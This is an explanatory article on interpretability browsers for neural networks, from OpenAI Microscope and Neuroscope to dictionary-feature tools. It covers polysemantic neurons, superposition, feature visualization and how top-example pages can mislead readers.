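# From single-neuron viewers to dictionary-feature browsers

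## What a unit browser shows, and why one neuron can respond to several things

A unit browser is a website with a page for each internal unit of a neural network. The page shows which inputs make the unit respond and often what the unit does to the network's output. From 2020 to 2023 the units were single neurons. Since then they have mostly been dictionary features, which are directions that a second, smaller network (a sparse autoencoder) learns from the activity of many neurons at once. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform by the engineer Johnny Lin, now lets users search over 50 million units.

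### Neurons, activations and MLP layers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and its activation is the number it takes on a given input. Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*, where the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron multiplies them by its weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the products, which gives 0.666. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, in this case the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation stays at 0.666. Another neuron in the layer has only negative weights. Its sum is about −3, so its activation is zero. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is well above zero.

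Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running sum called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the width of the stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A neuron in a language model is one of these hidden units, just after the nonlinear function. The one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* has 512 neurons.

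In convolutional networks, the older standard for images, "neuron" usually means a filter that slides across the picture, so it produces a map of activations instead of one number.

### What a page holds

A typical page has four parts:

- the top examples, meaning the texts or images from some fixed dataset on which the unit's activation is highest
- a histogram of activations, often with a density figure, the share of tokens on which the unit is active at all
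- the output effects, which in a language model are the tokens that the unit makes more or less likely as the next one
- a label of a few words, which a person or a language model has written.

One unit on Neuronpedia is labeled "documentation links and related topics". It most strongly promotes the tokens "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and the tokens it suppresses include "official" and "documentation" in several languages. Its input and output are related, since it is active around links to documentation and promotes words that often head such pages. Its density is 0.006%.

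Every part of a page depends on the text in its dataset. Another Neuronpedia page, for a dictionary feature in Google's Gemma 2 27B model, lists a dataset of 24,576 prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection. Each prompt has 128 tokens, for a total of about 3.1 million. At the page's density of 0.005%, the unit would be active on roughly 160 of those tokens, and the top examples are a selection from them. The output list on this page is also much harder to read, because "And" comes first, followed by a string of Japanese fragments.

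### The bet behind the pages

A page per unit is useful only if a reader can understand a network by understanding its parts one at a time. Bricken and colleagues say their field aims to break a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, then reason from those components and their interactions to the network's behaviour. The main argument for this approach is that the space of a layer's possible states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can survey it, whereas a layer with N separate parts needs N explanations. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables, because a reader can't make sense of a line of code without knowing what its variables stand for.

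Neurons were the obvious candidates for the parts, and there was a mathematical reason to expect them to mean something, which is easiest to see by contrast with the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling steps, only linear operations read from the stream and write to it. One could therefore rotate its coordinate axes, undo the rotation in the weights that come next, and have a model with exactly the same outputs. So there is no particular reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean something.

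Rotating the axes in the hidden part of an MLP layer changes the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees first, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that matter in this way a privileged basis, and argue that such a basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. When a concept has its own neuron, the ReLU can cut off weak evidence for it without disturbing anything else.

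Early findings were encouraging. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In vision models, one group published two papers and presented seven lines of evidence to establish that a handful of neurons detect curves.

### Polysemantic neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept (a property of the input that a person can name). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard example from vision is a neuron that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the one-layer language model of Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text.

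Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and changing that activation alters the model's behaviour in connection with both. A mixed list of top examples is not enough, because it bears only on the first condition.

Researchers often find neurons that respond to several things. Lawrence Chan says in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found these polysemantic neurons. He cites a 2020 study of a small language model in which the neurons examined fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. *Softmax Linear Units* reports blinded tests in which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of the MLP neurons in ordinary transformers.

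It is less certain how many of these neurons are truly polysemantic, because "unrelated" is a human judgement. A neuron may track something coherent that the observer has no word for. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks at words such as "bank", where the same neurons fire for the side of a river and for the financial institution. Standard measures count all of these neurons as shared by two concepts. Most of them turn out to encode the word form regardless of its meaning, so they respond to one thing, and only a small remainder seems to be really shared.

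### Three concepts on two neurons

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and it represents more concepts than that space has dimensions. The directions must therefore overlap, and some neurons must respond to several concepts. Chan insists on distinguishing polysemanticity, which is an observed phenomenon, from superposition, which is one explanation of it.

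A layer with two neurons is enough to show the effect on a browser. Suppose it represents three concepts. Korean text has the direction A = (1, 0), HTTP requests have B = (0, 1), and academic citations have C = (0.707, 0.707). When a concept is present, the layer's activations are the concept's direction multiplied by its strength.

| Input | Concept and strength | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
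| Korean news story | A, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Korean recipe | A, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Long HTTP request | B, 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Short HTTP request | B, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reference list | C, 1.3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Single citation | C, 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The page for neuron 1 would list the Korean news story, the reference list, the Korean recipe and the single citation, in that order. A reader would label the neuron "Korean text and citations". The page for neuron 2 would also mix HTTP requests with citations. Both pages would be accurate, but each neuron would seem to respond to unrelated things.

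Neither page shows that citations are a separate concept that deserves its own page as much as the other two. In this layer, a citation is represented by both neurons firing together and equally, but each page covers only one neuron. A careful reader might notice that citations appear on both pages, but the two lists would look much the same if neuron 1 responded to authors' names and neuron 2 to years of publication. To distinguish these cases, the reader would have to compare activations on the same inputs across pages. With 512 neurons, there are 130,816 pairs to compare, and a concept can involve more than two neurons.

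Shorter top lists could be more misleading. If the dataset had many Korean texts that strongly activate neuron 1, the first page would show no citations, and the neuron would appear to respond only to Korean.

### Why sparsity makes the packing cheap

When directions overlap, one feature also produces a reading along another's direction, which the literature calls interference. In the example, a Korean text of strength 1 produces a reading of 0.71 along direction C. A later layer can remove this false reading by subtracting 0.75 and applying a ReLU, though this also reduces the reading for a real citation of strength 1 to 0.25.

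No threshold helps when A and B are present together. If both have strength 1, the neurons have activations (1, 1), the same as for a citation of strength 1.41 on its own, so nothing downstream of these two neurons can distinguish the two cases.

This ambiguity causes fewer errors when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are present in any one input. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of inputs, C appears alone 99 times as often as A and B appear together without it, so a later layer that treats the pattern (1, 1) as a citation will nearly always be right. If each concept appears in half of all inputs, the two cases are equally common and the layer will be right only half the time.

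Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate this trade-off for an even smaller case, in which two concepts share a single number. One concept pushes the number to +1, the other pushes it to −1, and each is present with probability p. A pair of ReLUs reads both correctly unless they occur together and cancel, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing one concept perfectly and dropping the other gives an error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1% its error is one-fiftieth as large. This advantage depends on the ReLUs being nonlinear, because the best linear reading recovers only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are.

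Trained networks, at least small ones, do learn such arrangements. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five synthetic concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the concepts were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

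Real layers have far more than two dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so the overlaps can be much smaller than the 0.707 between A and C. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active concepts than neurons and far fewer neurons than concepts.

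### Other explanations

None of this proves that superposition makes neurons in large language models polysemantic. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and Chan describes three ways neurons can become polysemantic without it.

A neuron can respond to several concepts even when there are no more concepts than neurons, because the concepts may not line up with the neurons. If two concepts are represented by perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both, although a rotation would separate them perfectly. Training can stop at a solution like this, which performs well but mixes concepts. Concepts that tend to occur together may also share a neuron. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which mixing is the better solution. One neuron, either on or off, has to help predict the next token for four equally common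 and mutually exclusive concepts. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

A network may also represent concepts non-linearly, so that a direction alone does not determine the meaning. Chan cites an experiment on the vision model InceptionV1 in which scaling up one layer's activations, without changing their direction, changed the model's answer from "cougar" to "fire screen". He still expects linear directions to account for most behaviour.

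Alternatively, there may be no separate concepts to find. A network that has memorised a large set of arbitrary items could give each one a binary code, just as the on/off settings of three switches can label eight objects. Each switch is on for four of the objects, which need not have anything in common. Chan says the known constructions look too contrived for ordinary training to produce, but he does not rule out something similar.

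Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of observed polysemanticity, and he has no demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured the share of each cause in a trained network. The cause affects how many pages a browser needs. If concepts are only rotated away from the neurons, a layer needs no more pages than it has neurons, and the right rotation would give each concept its own page. Under superposition, no rotation can do that, because the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons.

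## OpenAI Microscope: a page for every neuron of a vision model

In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in a small set of image-recognition networks. The announcement gives the number of networks as eight in its first sentence and nine further down. InfoQ reports eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reports nine, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2. AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in classifying photographs, in 2012, and InceptionV1 won it in 2014.

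Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists four kinds of visualization on the site:

- feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly excite one neuron
- dataset examples, which are the neuron's top examples from the training images
- synthetic tuning curves, which plot the neuron's response to a series of artificial test patterns
- DeepDream images, which are synthetic images that excite a whole layer.

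OpenAI hoped the site would help researchers in three ways. The software for making these pictures was already open source but tedious to use, and a ready-made page cut the wait from minutes to seconds. Every neuron also had its own link, so a reader could inspect the exact neuron that a paper discussed and know which of several versions of InceptionV1 it came from. Finally, visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours, so OpenAI did it once and shared the results with people who couldn't afford to.

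### How feature visualization makes an image

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alex Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert in the online journal Distill, explains how to make an image that excites a chosen neuron:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record the neuron's activation.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, how much a small change in that pixel would raise the activation. These numbers form the gradient.
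4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, and go back to step 2.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each with brightness 0.5, and a neuron's activation is twice the first pixel minus the second. The activation starts at 0.5. The gradient is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.7 and 0.4 and raises the activation to 1.0. A real image has many thousands of pixels, and the gradient in a real network changes from step to step, but the procedure is the same.

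On its own, this procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that strongly excites the neuron but looks like nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints, called regularization. They may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image after each step. They may also shift, rotate or rescale it slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the neuron after such changes. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or the constraint.

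Dataset examples can be ambiguous because things in photographs occur together. The top photographs for a wheel detector might nearly all show whole cars, so a reader couldn't tell whether the neuron responds to wheels, bodywork or roads. A synthetic image can separate these because the procedure that generates it adds only what raises the neuron's activation.

Synthetic images have the opposite weakness, since each run usually gives one extreme example. For neuron 143 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, the basic procedure produces eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes. The dataset examples include a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to fur texture.

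Microscope offered both synthetic and natural images as evidence, and the natural images, the simpler kind, turned out to be more useful to readers. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people could predict a network's activations after seeing images that strongly excite a unit. With synthetic images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With natural images they were significantly more accurate, and also faster and more confident.

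### Checking a claim about a car detector

OpenAI illustrates the use of links with a claim one researcher might make to another. The claim is that neuron 447 in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 (4c:447) is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237) in an earlier layer.

A reader can check this claim by opening three pages. On the page for 4b:373, the synthetic image and the photographs should both show wheels. If the photographs also showed plates and clock faces, "circle detector" would be a better label and the claim would need rewording. The reader can check the other two pages for windows and cars in the same way.

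These pictures can't show that the car detector is built from the other two. A car neuron and a wheel neuron would both respond to photographs of cars even if no connection ran between them, so the evidence for this part of the claim has to come from the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains how to read them. It is the first article in Distill's Circuits series, a project to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 by studying its neurons and the connections between them. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects one neuron to another, with a weight for each relative position in the picture. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one from that position. The car detector responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top, so the wheel grid should be positive in its lower part and the window grid in its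 upper part. The article links to separate pages of weights for 4c:447 and 4b:237.

They wanted several kinds of evidence before trusting a label, and they gave seven arguments for curve detectors. These neurons, in layer mixed3b, respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. A Microscope page could supply material for the first three arguments: the synthetic images show curves, the dataset examples show curves, and artificial curves excite the neurons only near the expected orientation. For the fourth, they rotated images and found that as one curve detector stopped firing, the next one in the family started. The last three concern weights. The incoming weights form a readable method for detecting curves, later neurons use the result to detect things like circles and spirals, and a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original.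 They still didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, and they couldn't rule out rare cases in which something else makes the neurons fire.

### What browsing helped to find

OpenAI says that quick browsing was essential for finding neurons that nobody had predicted, such as high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other is smooth. Olah and colleagues did not understand them at first, but now think the pattern helps the network find the edges of objects, because the background of a photograph is often out of focus. They also found the same type of neuron in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet.

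In March 2021 OpenAI added pages for every neuron in one version of CLIP, a network that learned from images together with text. Some of its neurons are multimodal, meaning they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. The best known responds to spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered this neuron through its dataset examples, according to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The notes also mention that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activations, which a page of top examples would not reveal.

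OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes most neurons in this version of CLIP as readily interpretable. For neuron 1330, which responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", the researchers went beyond looking at pictures. They got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making the neuron fire, so the neuron's label had predicted something about the network's behaviour.

The same post describes a concept that has no page in Microscope. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and can sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The concept also did not seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that a direction across many neurons, or some more complicated structure, holds the information.

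OpenAI's announcement of Microscope is still online and links to the site. In it, OpenAI promised to add more models within months, and CLIP was one of those added. OpenAI did not say in either post how long it would maintain the site, and it is unclear whether the site is still available and maintained.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between them formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

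InceptionV1 already had a well-known counterexample in the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* had shown its mixed images in 2017 and taken such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had also found neurons whose synthetic images were hybrids, such as a yellow dog merged with a bathtub, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). The same hybrid often appeared regardless of where the procedure started.

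Olah and colleagues report that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these share a subtle property, such as a shape common to headlights and eyes. The synthetic images count against this, because they show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

"Zoom In" calls polysemantic neurons "a major challenge" for the Circuits project. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that single connection stands for 25 possible relations between concepts, which can't be considered separately. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron could mean that cats are evidence for what the later neuron detects, or that cars are. The paper expresses the hope that researchers might one day "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, or train networks that have no polysemantic neurons in the first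 place.

The car detector from OpenAI's announcement has the same problem one layer later. Olah and colleagues expected the next layer to have a car detector too, but the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. They see this as superposition, which does little harm here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. A reader who followed the links from wheels and windows to cars would next reach a set of pages mostly about dogs, where the car photographs might look like mistakes. The network already had a neuron for cars alone, so an inability to tell cars from dogs can't explain the mixing in this case.

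### Neurons compared with random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already raised a more general objection to studying neurons one at a time. They asked whether a single neuron means more than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. For both AlexNet and a network for handwritten digits, they collected the images that most excite single neurons. They then drew a random direction, meaning a random weight for every neuron in the layer, and collected the images with the highest weighted sum.

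The images for random directions had as much in common as those for single neurons. For example, one neuron responded to round strokes in the lower part of a digit, and one random direction responded to loops at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, and that its individual coordinates are not special. If so, readers would have found Microscope pages for random mixtures of neurons equally convincing.

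Their evidence was a few rows of top images, judged by eye. Images with similar activations tend to look alike, so the extreme images in almost any direction may appear to have a theme. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgement with a count over a large labelled dataset.

The dataset has 1,197 labelled concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method highlights the image regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions that carry each label. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. The method then counts how many different concepts have a detector in the layer.

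"Network Dissection" tested the claim of Szegedy and colleagues that random directions are as interpretable as individual neurons. It applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A rotation loses no information, and accuracy was almost the same when the later layers were retrained on the original activations (51.9%) and on the rotated ones (51.7%). The neurons were therefore much more interpretable than random directions, although the network's accuracy didn't depend on that interpretability.

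Zhou and colleagues also show how the earlier study could have missed the difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

The count doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. A score of 0.04 is a low threshold, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Each neuron also gets only its best label, so a polysemantic neuron still counts as a detector. One illustrated neuron, from a version of InceptionV1 trained to recognise scenes, responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

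Neurons are more interpretable than random directions, but they aren't necessarily the best choice. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that dictionary features did better than neurons on its measure of interpretability, and that directions from k-means, a simple method of grouping similar activation patterns, did better still.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to re-examine some of the neurons that the Circuits researchers had studied most closely. Olah and colleagues had described the curve detectors as together covering every orientation. Gorton found orientations at which no neuron responded, and dictionary features that filled several of these gaps. One neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features, one for each orientation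 and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on activity, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was partly a fault of the method. Gorton presents these as early examples and doesn't claim to have systematically tested how common they are.

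## Neuroscope: the texts that most excite each language-model neuron

In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had worked at Anthropic, published Neuroscope, a counterpart to Microscope for language models. The website has a page for every MLP neuron in 25 models, including four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, three models from the open Pythia family and a range of small models that Nanda trained.

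Each page shows the 20 passages that most activate the neuron. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) reports that each passage has 1,024 tokens and that each token's colour shows how strongly it activates the neuron. Nanda chose the text to match each model's training data. For models trained on the Pile, he searched 2 billion tokens, or almost two million passages, so a page shows about one passage in 100,000.

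Neuroscope shows only text from its dataset, with no synthetic examples. The procedure that generates Microscope's synthetic images changes every pixel slightly at each step, but text cannot be changed this gradually because a token can only be replaced with a different token. Researchers who tried to adapt the procedure to language models mostly failed.

Browsing can still turn up patterns nobody would have thought to look for. For example, neuron 456 in one of Nanda's one-layer models fires on "the" after "love", and the passages seem to come from the comments on arts-and-crafts blogs.

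### How Nanda advises reading a page

Nanda considers top examples a somewhat unreliable but useful method. A consistent pattern in the passages on a page is fairly good evidence that the model represents the pattern and that the neuron responds strongly to it, but the neuron may also respond to other things.

Readers can also get the pattern wrong. They may choose a label that is too broad, such as "cutlery" for a neuron that responds only to forks, or too narrow, such as "romance novels" for a neuron that responds to all fiction, if most of the fiction in the dataset is romance. Nanda advises trying to prove the label wrong by writing new texts, some that should excite the neuron and some that shouldn't. He published code for an interactive version of the site for this purpose, in which a user types a text and sees the neuron's activation on each token.

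He gives the example of a neuron that fires at the end of "Eiffel Tower", which the model reads as the four tokens "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Deleting either word stops the neuron from firing, which seems to confirm the label. But the neuron might depend only on "E", "iff" and "Tower", and fire just as strongly with another token in place of "el". To find out, the reader has to replace the tokens one at a time.

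In models like GPT-2, text after a highlighted token can't have affected the neuron's activation on that token, because the model processes text from left to right. A neuron can promote several output words at once. One that fires on "ice cream" could promote "sundae", "parlour" and "cone", so explaining one of those words doesn't necessarily explain the neuron.

DeepDecipher, a 2023 website, combined Neuroscope's passages with explanations by GPT-4 and added a search for neurons that respond to a given token. Garde and colleagues warn that all the methods on their site rely on top examples, which may not represent a neuron's behaviour in general.

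### What the top 20 leave out

A neuron can look monosemantic at its highest activations but respond to several concepts at all lower ones. In the two-neuron layer, for example, enough Korean texts would fill neuron 1's page and leave no room for citations. The concepts missing from a page might still account for nearly all the tokens on which the neuron is active, because the concept that activates it most strongly can also be the rarest.

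Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) report in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model fires on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when they ran the model on 10 billion tokens of its training text, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples showed it firing on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Those examples are on Neuroscope, where a reader would reasonably conclude that the neuron detects one German word. Searching more text can make the problem worse, because the 20 highest activations then come from an even more extreme part of the range.

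A concept that a model represents can also be missing from every neuron's page. Bricken and colleagues searched a 512-neuron model for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples. They found only one, which had one Arabic example and eighteen in English. They established by other means that the model does represent Arabic script, but someone browsing its neurons would not have learned this.

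The obvious remedy for showing only top examples is to show examples from the whole activation range, as Bricken and colleagues did in their 2023 browser. This can change how neurons compare with transcoder features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on top examples but noticeably worse on examples from across the range.

### One neuron, several meanings

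The choice of dataset can also mislead readers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this before Neuroscope existed, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the last layer computes at a special marker token as a summary of the sentence. They called each of the 768 positions a neuron.

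In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about what a particular song means. In the question-answering passages, they describe historical events and begin with a date. In the novels, they describe characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list alone suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

To find out how common this is, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others contained the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, and 29 contained random sentences. The two annotators who judged each set both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

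Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- The datasets occupy different regions of the space of activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region in each dataset. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from.
- Sentences that are close together in this space tend to be similar. The top sentences in a given direction are often neighbours, so they share a theme even if the direction itself has no meaning.
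- People see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

Nanda instead suspects that each neuron responds to several concepts with different strengths, and that each dataset contains only some of them, so the strongest one present fills the list. In the two-neuron layer, if a dataset had no Korean texts, neuron 1's list would be filled with citations. If he is right, each list shows a concept the neuron does respond to, but if the similarity of neighbouring sentences causes the result, a list may show nothing about the neuron.

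The result for random directions favours the second cause, at least for BERT's final layer. It is weaker evidence about the neurons on Neuroscope, because the 768 numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP layer. There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean more than a random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about the BERT study. But in their own comparison, on MLP neurons, single neurons predicted the presence of particular two-word phrases better than random mixtures did.

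Some of BERT's directions did keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency steadily rose or fell from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only about 2% of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

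They recommend testing every label on several datasets. Nanda adds that it helps to search a model's training data, as Neuroscope does. This only partly solves the problem, since the German examples for neuron 111 come from the model's own training data.

### Starting from the concept

Neuroscope's readers start with a neuron and guess its concept. Gurnee and colleagues started with a concept instead, using a method they call sparse probing. They labelled text according to whether the concept was present, then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations of at most *k* neurons in a layer. Depending on whether the classifier needs one neuron or more, the concept may have its own neuron or be spread over several. The team tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

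Their clearest evidence of superposition comes from the early layers. They probed for 21 compound expressions such as "social security", whose words mean something else separately. For each expression, they found many single neurons that fired on the full expression but hardly at all when either word was paired with a different one. On ordinary text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word sequences, some of which activated them more strongly than "social security" did.

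The neurons were much more informative together. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three of them from the same layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. To see why this works, suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security" and up to 3 on various other phrases that don't activate the other two neurons. No single neuron can identify "social security", but the sum is 6 for that phrase and at most 3 for any other, so a threshold between the two identifies it every time.

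Word sequences suit this arrangement because only one two-word sequence can end at a given token. The model never has to distinguish one phrase from two others that are present together, which no threshold could do in the two-neuron layer. Common phrases also far outnumber neurons. On Neuroscope, the pages for these three neurons would therefore be three lists of odd phrases, and a reader would have no reason to open them together.

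The middle layers looked more promising for studying single neurons. There the researchers found "context neurons", which are active throughout a certain kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go. One fires on the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when the surrounding code is in Go. Fixing the smallest model's French neuron at zero raised the model's average prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

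Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample contains it. They also show that a good score can easily hide a second concept. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 at detecting scientific paper titles, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The test compared titles with randomly chosen other tokens, which included too few headings to affect the score much.

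All seven models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, and even the largest was far smaller than the leading models of 2023. Much of the analysis had to be improvised for each concept.

### SoLU, an activation function meant to tidy the neurons

Anthropic tried to solve the problem by changing the model. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP layers with one called SoLU. The usual functions act on each neuron separately, but SoLU multiplies each neuron's sum by its softmax share, which is *e* raised to that sum, divided by the total of the same quantity over all the neurons in the layer. A larger sum in one neuron therefore reduces the shares of the others.

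If four neurons have sums of 4, 1, 4 and 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, so the shares are 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.02. Multiplying each sum by its share gives activations of about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02, which leaves the two weaker neurons close to zero. If the sums are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron keeps about 3.8. If they are all 1, each neuron keeps only 0.25. A concept with its own neuron therefore passes through nearly intact, while a concept spread thinly over many neurons shrinks. The researchers hoped this would encourage the model to give concepts their own neurons.

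To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the paper's authors spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. For each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of the neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest size, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. The researchers don't know why the improvement was smaller there, but one possibility they suggest is that large models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

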